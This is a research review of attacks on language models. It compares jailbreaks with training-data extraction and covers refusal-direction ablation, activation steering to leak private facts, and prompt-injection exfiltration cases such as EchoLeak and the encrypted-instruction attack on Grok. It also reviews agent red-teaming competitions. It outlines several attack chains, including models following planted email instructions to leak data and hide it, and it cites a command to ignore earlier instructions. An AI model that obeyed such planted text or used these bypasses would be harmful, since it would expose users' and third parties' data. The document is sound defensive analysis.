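Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no jailbreak in the first phase, but after a number of requests, a Google filter against reciting copyrighted text began to return empty replies. The researchers got fewer empty replies by changing a setting and rewording their request. The new wording was arguably a very mild jailbreak. Grok 3 came closest to having no barrier, refusing only once, partway through *1984*.

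To check that the models weren't just guessing well, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four to have trained on it. All four failed to continue it, with or without the jailbreak.

Extracting *Harry Potter* cost about $120 with Claude, far more than a copy of the book, and $2.44 with Gemini. The cost matters more for texts that aren't on sale, but with those an attacker would also find it harder to tell whether the output was genuine.

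The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Three of the companies acknowledged the report. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### How much of a book counts as extracted

The choice of measure can change the result greatly, as a dispute about fine-tuning shows. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. They trained each model on one author's books, then gave it summaries of passages from other books, 81 in total. They report that the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books. The longest unbroken passage ran to more than 460 words, whereas GPT-4o without fine-tuning never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

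*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) accepts that the long passages are genuine but rejects the 85–90% figure. Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale University, worked on several of the other extraction experiments. The figure counts every run of five or more matching words and combines matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. Five words in a row can easily match by chance. The summaries also contained names, events and short phrases from the book. If a summary mentions two friends, a marsh and a late-night walk, a good writer could produce a short sentence that matches the novel without having read it. Liu and colleagues remove phrases that the output shares with the summary, but only if they are at least five words long.

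Cooper wanted to see the same test on books too new to be in the models' training data. The closest substitute, a version of GPT-4o that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on computer-generated stories, isn't reassuring. They describe this fine-tuning as yielding little extraction, but according to Cooper, the measure still credited the model with 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues also compared their test books with text generated for unrelated books and found far fewer matches. That helps rule out common phrases as the source of the matches, but the summaries could still have contributed, since a summary of another novel wouldn't contain the right names.

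A breakdown by match length in Liu and colleagues' paper supports much of this criticism. In the tests on authors the model hadn't been fine-tuned on, 76.6% of the words counted as extracted were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. Since the average score was 48.54%, the long matches cover only about 3% of a typical book. The stronger claim is much better supported for some books. In fine-tuned GPT-4o's output, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

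The attack is also impractical as a form of piracy. An attacker needs a copy of the book both to make the summaries and to pick out the genuine fragments afterwards. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o runs alone cost about $11,500. Still, the long passages are genuine, and they came from a model whose original version had shown almost no sign of containing them.

Fine-tuning may be the best example of a technique that both kinds of attacker can use. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples undid a model's refusals, and even harmless examples weakened them. Liu and colleagues also used harmless training examples. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore can't prevent either problem just by checking customers' examples for harmful content.

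### The same jailbreaks aimed at both goals

Most extraction studies don't test whether the same prompts would also produce malware, but Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested both. Its *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* covers 17 popular chatbots and writing tools as they stood on 10 November 2024. The team tried each of eight known techniques 25 times per product for each of eight goals. Five goals involved harmful content, and the other three were to extract the system prompt, training data and personal data. Six of the techniques used a single message, and two built up over a conversation. The table shows how often the techniques succeeded.

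| Goal | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Help with criminal activity | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| System prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | about 0% | 0% |

Placing a request inside a story was the most effective technique for eliciting harmful content, with success rates between 52.1% and 73.9% depending on the goal, but it leaked no training data. The only technique that leaked training data was a version of the 2023 repetition attack, which never produced harmful content. It succeeded in about ten of 425 attempts (2.4%), and all the successes were in one product. In the example Unit 42 describes, the leaked text came from a public tutorial website.

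Unit 42's conclusion that the products had strong protections against leaks may be too generous. ChatGPT also looked well protected in 2023 until somebody found the right attack, and the tests on Claude, Gemini and Grok, run a year after Unit 42's, recovered most of a novel from each. Those tests involved different models, but they also used a method suited to extraction, giving the model the exact opening of a text it had probably memorized.

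A story can make a harmful request look innocent, but it doesn't supply the words that would lead the model to reproduce a particular memorized text. This would explain why Unit 42's best jailbreak was useless for leaks. The testers also used different standards of success for the two goals. They judged by hand whether a reply contained harmful material, without checking whether the malware worked, so the gap between the percentages may overstate the difference in what a real attacker would gain.

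System prompts fell in between. Nearly all the leaks came from a direct command to ignore earlier instructions and print them, rather than from the same jailbreaks. That command succeeded in 9.9% of attempts.

The newest commercial models these experiments tested came out in 2025, and developers have since changed both their models and the filters around them. The results are therefore better evidence about how refusals and memorization relate than about what an attacker could extract today.

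### Extracting personal data

The clearest evidence that a deployed chatbot could leak personal data is still the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Of these, 16.9% contained real personal information that also appeared in the researchers' web datasets, including one person's email signature with contact details. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real information.

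But the attacker couldn't choose whose details the model revealed. Fine-tuning gave more control over the output but produced far less personal data. In Nasr and colleagues' later tests, three of GPT-3.5's 1,000 replies and two of GPT-4's contained a phone number or email address, and only after the models had been trained on previously extracted passages. A technique that extracts more training text overall doesn't necessarily extract more text that someone wants kept private.

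*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts only generated email addresses that appear in the training data, because models often invent plausible ones. It tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with no chat training and no refusals to get past, whose training data included internal emails from the American energy company Enron. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because the prompt was an email header with every field blank. Given this prompt 5,000 times, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

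Targeting a particular person usually takes more information. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, collected English web passages that ended in an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. They gave open models the 200 tokens before the detail and checked whether the models reproduced it exactly. They then repeated the test with the passages translated into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The models still reproduced some of the details, even though they had probably seen them only in English. A web search for a sample of the translations found no sign that they had appeared online before.

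A larger share of English leaks survived translation in models with better multilingual abilities. A much smaller share survived when Nazare and colleagues strayed from the original wording, even if the prompt stayed in English. A faithful translation into German could therefore work better than a loose paraphrase in English.

Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work that also used translation to get past refusals, by putting harmful requests into languages with little training data. But freely rewording a request, one of the most common ways to jailbreak a model, made extraction harder in this study. An attacker who wants a stranger's phone number also needs the text that surrounded it, perhaps from an archived copy of the page with the number removed. The study used small models that anyone can download, so the results don't show whether a commercial chatbot would give the same answers.

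Leaks can also increase while refusals stay largely the same. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) took three chat-trained models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and rewarded them for correctly answering harmless factual questions, none of which involved personal data. Afterwards it was easier to extract Enron email addresses that the models had memorized long before. The models never produced any of a set of decoy addresses that hadn't been in their training data, so they weren't just guessing more freely.

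The study covers only one kind of personal data from one company. Still, the models' reasoning ability and refusal behaviour hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those before release would not have noticed that the addresses had become easier to extract.

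## Whether refusals and memorized data share a mechanism inside the model

A common explanation for these extraction results is that safety training teaches a model to withhold knowledge without erasing it. If a model withholds weapons advice and memorized phone numbers by the same internal process, an attack that defeats that process could expose both. But training could also produce two separate processes, and an attack that defeats one might not affect the other.

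There is good evidence that models withhold memorized text, at least text from books. Liu and colleagues tested the same books on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one from before its instruction training and one from after. The earlier version reproduced a lot of text and the later one almost none. Fine-tuning the later version on Haruki Murakami's novels in English brought most of the text back, and the model even reproduced a lot of two French novels. Cooper's objection to counting short matches applies here too, but chance matches should affect all the versions about equally.

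### Activations and steering

To find out how a model withholds something, researchers look at its activations. These are long lists of numbers, one representing each token, which the model's layers update in turn as it processes text. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across a list. Researchers can look for a direction that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering.

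They can also erase a direction. If x is the list of activations and r is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, 5 and 10 for this one, and the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 + 8 = 11, which measures how strongly the direction is present. Subtracting 11 times the direction leaves −1.6 and 1.2. Repeating the multiplication and addition with these new numbers gives 0, so the subtraction has removed the refusal direction and left anything unrelated to it unchanged.

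Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, using 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. When they erased the resulting direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

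Erasing the direction hardly affected what the models knew. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test afterward, compared with 79.9% before. For harmful requests, then, training does seem to add refusal on top of the knowledge.

This account fits some newer models less well. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares how well newer open models and their predecessors resist this kind of refusal removal, commonly called abliteration. The newer model kept more of its refusals in four of five pairs, by as much as 36.9 percentage points, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. Training can also make refusals harder to remove. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a search for removable directions eliminated every refusal that Qwen3-8B had learned through ordinary training. When the training included such attacks, 88.8% to 99.9% of refusals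 survived. That test was fairly easy to pass because the training and the attack used related methods.

### Steering a model past its privacy refusals

In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied steering to refusals that protect personal information. They asked seven open models about each of 863 public figures whose sexual orientation is public knowledge. Between 1.5% and 84% of the replies disclosed an orientation, depending on the model.

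They then examined the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each head they trained a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from the head's activations whether the language model will refuse or disclose. The training examples covered up to 110 people, half of whom the model had refused to discuss. The probes used only activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Given one question that Llama 2 7B would refuse and one that would lead it to disclose, the best probe among the model's 1,024 heads identified the refusal about 89% of the time.

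Nakka and colleagues shifted the activations of the most predictive heads towards disclosure, then asked again about the people whose orientation the model had not disclosed.

| Model | People | Disclosed at least once | Disclosures judged true at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (81.6%) | 505 (80.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96.0%) | 260 (89.9%) |
| GLM-4 | 264 | 212 (80.3%) | 146 (68.8%) |

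These rates probably make the attack look more reliable than it is. Nakka and colleagues tried 66 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, and counted a person as a success if any combination worked. They also used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, both to draw up the original list of names and to judge whether the replies were true. They stopped their own checks once they had confirmed ten people per model.

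Sexual orientation also has only a few likely answers, so a model with no information about a person could easily guess the right one at least once in 66 attempts. Some of the confirmed replies also named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess and is better evidence that the model had been withholding information. The experiment therefore shows that these models withheld some true personal facts, but it gives a poor estimate of how many.

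It also covers only one attribute, and only for famous people, whose details probably appear on many web pages. A private person's phone number may appear on just one, and getting past a refusal wouldn't supply the surrounding text that the model may need to reproduce the number.

### Comparing privacy refusals with other refusals

The heads that Nakka and colleagues steered don't necessarily correspond to Arditi and colleagues' direction. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Nakka and colleagues compared refusals with disclosures for the same question. Neither team erased the direction behind refusals of harmful requests and then checked whether the model would also reveal private facts.

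In the closest available comparison, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 kinds of refusal in chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds involved crime or hate speech, and others involved questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Privacy was not a category of its own. The broader safety categories may include some requests for personal data, but the results don't separate those requests from the rest.

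Cosine similarity compares two directions, giving 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for crime and hate speech had a similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete questions had a similarity of 0.13. Erasing a direction derived from safety refusals stopped Gemma from refusing the test requests about crime and hate speech, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in four categories unrelated to safety.

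The different kinds of refusal nevertheless had a lot in common. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. At best, erasing a direction built from mixed examples overcame 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model.

Whether a privacy refusal is closer to a safety refusal or to an admission of ignorance may depend on how the model declines. "I can't share personal information" resembles the former, and "I don't have that information" resembles the latter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with safety refusals in six models, and finds that their activations are less alike than those for matched control questions. A jailbreak that suppresses safety refusals might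 therefore work on a model that gives the first reply when asked for a phone number, but not on one that gives the second. A model that gives the second reply may also not have the number.

Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are also partly separate processes. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests either as ordinary conversation or as tasks using software tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but only 9.6% with tools, although its activations still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could recognize requests for malware and requests for phone numbers in different ways but refuse both through a partly shared final step. That would fit Joad and colleagues' results, but confirming it would require tests with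 privacy requests.

Even if the final step is shared, removing it may not make the model give the withheld fact. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* includes tests with questions about film directors, a harmless stand-in for facts a developer might want to protect. An attack reduced refusals from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1% in models whose training was meant to mislead attackers about which direction controls refusal. But the attack was designed to stop refusals, and a model that no longer refuses can still give the wrong name.

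### Directions that increase leaks of personal data

Personal data can also leak from models that have never learned to refuse. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) took three models without chat training and fine-tuned them on two collections of emails, one from Enron and one from members of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body.

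Arditi and colleagues' method of subtracting averages didn't work well here, because models seldom write personal details and no set of prompts reliably made them do so. Marchyok and colleagues instead had each model generate 200,000 texts. Software marked anything that looked like an email address, phone number or name, and the researchers searched for a vector that made the marked tokens more likely, without needing to know which details were real.

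Adding the vector at the first token increased the number of genuine training records recovered in 27 of 36 comparisons with existing attacks. In the best case, it raised the number of different names recovered from the Enron version of Llama 3 8B from 38,411 to 51,810. In the worst, it reduced the number of email addresses recovered from the same model trained on the other collection from 3,840 to 273. Subtracting the vector from a much smaller model reduced leaks, usually without damaging the model's writing.

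The vector that Marchyok and colleagues describe as an internal mechanism behind leaks of personal data may be closer to a general tendency to write such data. In one test, it worked best when only a quarter of the marked details were genuine, which suggests that it didn't depend on the model having memorized those details. A model that writes more email addresses will also produce more real ones.

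The vector can't work by suppressing refusals in these models, since they had no safety training. Marchyok and colleagues didn't test whether it would overcome the refusals of a chat model. Their models had just been trained on large numbers of emails, so they had far more personal data to reveal than a typical model might. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports no personal information in the Gemma 3 outputs that Google classified as memorized. Google didn't steer the models, though, and steering might have revealed some.

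### Memorized text and uncertainty

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, give a different account of leaks, in which a model tends to produce memorized text after it becomes very uncertain about what comes next. They measure this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. H is zero when one token has all the probability and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens share it equally.

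The evidence begins with the repetition attack that worked on ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers gave Llama 2 70B, a model without chat training, 500 prompts that asked it to repeat something, and it stopped repeating in 78% of cases. It then usually wrote nonsense, but when it produced memorized text, a sustained rise in entropy came first. In one example, entropy rose for a stretch before the model recited "The Lord is my shepherd", the opening of Psalm 23.

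Ko and colleagues consider this rise necessary for such leaks but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary looks thin. In their later comparison of attacks, the repetition attack produced verbatim training text in only one of 500 replies (0.2%) from this model. If the original observation rests on similarly few cases, the next leak could easily occur without the rise.

They also tested the idea more directly by searching for strings of tokens that made the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. The table gives the percentage of replies from Llama 2 70B and its chat version that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

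| Input | Without chat training | Chat version | Chat version after mismatched fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Tokens chosen to maximize uncertainty | 22.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Maximizing uncertainty doubled the rate in the model without chat training. In the chat version, it made no difference until the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions paired with wrong answers, and even then the gap was only 15 replies to 12. The fine-tuning was meant to both confuse the model and weaken its safety training, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. Across three chat models, the combined attack produced verbatim text in 2.8% to 6.0% of replies.

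Still, the results for models without chat training suggest that an attacker can extract memorized text without bypassing refusal. A string of unrelated tokens contains no request for harmful or private content that could trigger a refusal, and these models had no safety training to overcome. The same method would be of little use to someone who wants malware, because the model has to interpret the request and write coherent code, which is hard when the input disrupts its normal processing.

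### The claim that one weakness serves both attacks

Paim, Mansilha and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit claim of a shared mechanism in *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks*. They argue that a model's internal representations contain poorly trained regions, corresponding to kinds of text that were rare in its training data, and that unusual inputs can push the model into these regions. They suggest that the model may then output memorized data or stop following its safety training.

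Paim and colleagues tried ten harmful requests on each of seven unnamed chatbots, allowing up to five turns per request. Of the 70 attempts, 59 succeeded. One chatbot complied with only one request and otherwise produced nonsense. The technique combined unusual text with familiar tricks, such as presenting requests as fiction and escalating gradually. They didn't test the unusual text separately from the familiar tricks, so the tricks may account for most of the successes. They used only the chatbots' public interfaces and measured no activations, so they inferred the poorly trained regions from the chatbots' behaviour.

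The evidence for data extraction is much weaker, and it comes from an image generator rather than any of the chatbots. The generator responded to meaningless prompts with portraits, mostly of young East Asian women. Paim and colleagues ran 12 of the portraits through two reverse image search tools. At least one tool found a match for 11, and both identified the same person for eight.

A match in an image search shows that a portrait looks like someone whose pictures are online, but not that the generator memorized a picture of that person. Paim and colleagues didn't trace any portrait to a training image or check how often portraits from ordinary prompts would produce a match. They extracted no training text and describe the leak of confidential data as hypothetical. They didn't show that any system had both problems, so the study doesn't support the idea of a shared weakness.

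### From open models to deployed ones

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which anyone who downloads an open model has. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. Refusals in open models are therefore weak protection for either kind of information.

A user of a hosted service can only send text, but Arditi and colleagues found one case where text had the same effect as steering. Adding a string of seemingly meaningless characters to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B almost to its level for harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This result covers only one string and one very small model, and they warn that their findings may not hold for the leading commercial models.

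Hosted services also have safeguards outside the model, such as the filter that interrupted Gemini's recitation of books. A filter that compares outputs with copyrighted text works the same way whether or not the model has refused, but it wouldn't stop newly written malware. An attacker who found a shared weakness inside a hosted model might therefore get only harmful output or only memorized data.

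The companies that run these models could do an experiment missing from the research on open ones. They could erase the direction behind refusals of harmful requests, then ask for personal details the model has probably memorized and for the same kinds of details about invented people. If the model began to give correct phone numbers, and not just more of them, that would be good evidence that one mechanism had been blocking both harmful answers and memorized data.

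## What changes when the model has access to private data and tools

The extraction and steering experiments tested for private data in a model's weights. Many companies now connect their models to mailboxes, shared files and web browsers, which usually hold private data that was never in any training set.

These connections also change what a bad output can do. If a chatbot with no connections writes something harmful, somebody has to read it and act on it, but other software may act on a connected assistant's output immediately. The model writes the name of a file and the service opens it, or it writes a web address and a browser loads it. Loading an address sends its text to whoever runs the site, so an assistant that puts a password in a web address may give the password to a stranger. The service acts with the user's permissions, so an outsider who can influence the output can use those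 permissions without logging in.

Stealing data this way requires three conditions, which Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the "lethal trifecta": the model has access to private data, it is exposed to text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. If the model can't send data out, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the attacker won't receive the data.

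### From an email to stolen data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, only an employee's email address. The attack, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse in *EchoLeak*, went through six parts of the system:

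1. The mail server delivered the email, which was plain text with no malware attached.
2. A classifier that looks for prompt injection let the email through, because its instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI.
3. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all into the model's context window.
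4. The model followed the instructions in the email. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address in its answer.
5. An output filter that removes links to outside sites missed this one, because it didn't recognize the format.
6. The employee's browser tried to load the address automatically, as if it were a picture. A browser rule allowed pictures only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a Microsoft service that fetches outside pages on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker's server.

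The employee did not click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer.

The failures at steps 2, 5 and 6 were gaps in filters, which a company can close one by one. Step 4 is harder to fix because text from outside the company determined what the model did with the company's data. The trust boundary that failed there is the one Zhou and colleagues describe inside the context window, where nothing enforces it. A jailbreak crosses that boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's messages, while an attack like EchoLeak crosses it between the user's messages and third-party content.

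Aim's researchers call the failure at step 4 an "LLM scope violation". Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it. That kind of security flaw is old, but this case was unusual because the email contained ordinary sentences and no code.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak was probably less of an advance than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case in which somebody turned prompt injection into a working data theft from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email led the assistant to collect the victim's mail and hide it in a link. That attack required the victim to click the link, while EchoLeak required no click.

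### Why EchoLeak received a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count, and one example of such an impact is an increase in an attacker's access. This version of the rules is newer than EchoLeak, but EchoLeak easily meets the definition, since it let someone without an account at a company read its files. The official record, copied by GCVE (2025), describes an unauthorized attacker disclosing information over a network.

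Microsoft, which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both records list the attack as requiring no privileges and no action by the victim.

The rules may also explain why jailbreaks seldom get a number. Getting around "inherently imperfect detection" isn't normally a vulnerability, so if the email had only evaded Microsoft's classifier, without the theft that followed, it probably wouldn't have qualified. Jailbreaks get around refusal training and misuse classifiers, which are also imperfect, and they give the attacker an answer rather than access to somebody's account.

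But the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and the program advises numbering authorities to accept a vendor's own finding that a vulnerability exists. A developer that regarded its refusal policy as a security policy could presumably assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks of its models.

OpenAI's CVE policy explicitly excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, which would exclude some data thefts very similar to EchoLeak. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect data from the user's inbox and visit a URL containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the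 victim's computer might have shown no trace of it. The lack of a CVE number is weak evidence that a vendor doesn't consider a flaw a security problem, although having one is good evidence that it does.

Minutes of a CVE Board meeting record a working group's view that most AI flaws arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. EchoLeak fits this description because Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have had no company files to leak without a connection to the company's data.

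Researchers have kept finding similar flaws in Copilot. SearchLeak, which Microsoft assigned a vulnerability number in June 2026, began with one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attacker could reach whatever the signed-in user could, including one-time login codes that were still valid. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its published severity table puts thefts that need a click one level lower. CoSnitch, which affected the personal version of Copilot until August 2026, let a web page plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. According to the United Nations University, these instructions survived even a password change. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers another set of numbered flaws, which have also been patched.

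### The same concealment on Grok and Gemini

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack technique that it had used both to steal a user's data and to get models to produce forbidden content. The technique, described in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), hides instructions in strongly encrypted text. A filter that only reads the text can't decipher it, but a model that can run code can decrypt it. The instructions then appear as the output of the model's own program, and the models tended to treat them as more trustworthy than the same words on a web page.

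Adversa's attack on Grok targeted the user. Adversa put the encrypted text on a web page and asked Grok to summarize the page, as any user might. Grok decrypted the instructions, collected the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation, and opened a web address that contained them, all without asking for confirmation or showing a warning. The trust boundary that failed in EchoLeak also failed here, and Grok's browsing tool had no effective limit on where it could send data.

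Adversa calls this a zero-click attack, which slightly overstates it. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes that the attacker would have to persuade the target to have Grok look at the page, whereas the EchoLeak email arrived without any action by the target.

In the attack on Gemini, the user was the attacker. A single prompt containing encrypted text got the model to write several paragraphs on building an incendiary weapon, which it normally refuses to do. Gemini also encrypted its answer, so the output filter could not read it. A modified version of the attack revealed Gemini's system prompt.

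Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June, including through xAI's bug bounty programme. The company acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked on 19 August and the next day, when Ars Technica published *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). Adversa didn't report the Gemini attack to Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The Gemini attack's success rate had fallen sharply by August, for reasons Adversa couldn't determine.

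This is good evidence that one technique can serve both kinds of attacker, though Adversa published no success rates and sells a product that it says blocks the attack. Both attackers use the technique to get instructions past a filter. Grok could leak a stranger's conversation because it had that conversation in its context and could open any web address, and neither condition depends on encryption.

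### Three threat models

The Grok and Gemini attacks put the user in opposite roles. Training-data extraction is a third arrangement, where the user attacks someone who may never have used the service.

| | User as attacker (jailbreak) | User as victim (prompt injection) | Data subject as victim (training-data extraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | An outsider who can place text where the model will read it | The user |
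| Who is harmed | Third parties, if the attacker uses the output | The user, or the user's employer | A person or rights holder whose text the model memorized |
| Where the gain comes from | The model's skills and knowledge | Files, messages and tools that the victim's account can reach | The model's weights |
| Whose permissions the attacker uses | Their own | The victim's | Their own |
| What the service's logs show | The attacker's account | The victim's account | The attacker's account |
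| Example | Gemini's answer about an incendiary weapon | EchoLeak, or the theft from Grok | The 2023 repetition attack on ChatGPT |

Prompt injection and training-data extraction can both breach confidentiality, but they have little else in common. Extraction is much closer to a jailbreak in who the attacker is and what access they have. Account monitoring can therefore catch somebody who keeps asking for malware or memorized phone numbers. After a prompt injection, however, the suspicious requests come from the victim's account, and banning it would only harm the victim further.

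The columns can also overlap. For example, a user might jailbreak a hospital's assistant to read another patient's records. In this case the user is the attacker, but the data is stored outside the model's weights.

### Competitions to attack agents

That hospital case was one of 44 scenarios in a public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with Britain's AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. Participants broke every model and achieved every type of harmful behaviour the organizers had targeted.

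The competition is unusually useful because it scored both leaks and forbidden content. The table gives average success rates as a percentage of user sessions, which is presumably why they are higher than 3.4%. In a direct attack, the participant talked to the agent, while in an indirect attack the instructions were in other material the agent read, such as a log file.

| Goal | Direct | Indirect | All |
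|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting an unauthorized objective | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones for all three goals that had results for both routes. Their success rate was over three times as high for prohibited content, nearly four times as high for leaks and almost nine times as high for actions. So attackers who can plant text in an agent's data seem to gain an advantage for each of these goals. But the scenarios differed across routes and goals, and some may have been easier, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either.

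Zou and colleagues also found templates that worked for many goals when an attacker changed only the harmful task. One succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those on Llama 3.3 70B. Since it worked for more than half of the behaviours on Gemini, it probably served several of the four goals. Success across goals with nearly the same wording is stronger evidence of a shared technique than the success rates are.

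Successful attacks often worked on other models too, especially if they had first broken one of the more robust ones. When the researchers retested 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, one try per behaviour elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten tries per behaviour elicited nearly all of them on most models.

A second competition tested only indirect attacks, and most of its scenarios required the agent to take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so even at 0.5% a persistent attacker could expect about one success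 in 200 tries.

These rates are per attempt instead of per session, so they are not comparable with those in the table. The conditions also favored the participants, who could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. However, each attack had only one turn to succeed.

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions. That seems plausible, though the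 gap between Opus and Qwen suggests that training can make attacks much harder to find.

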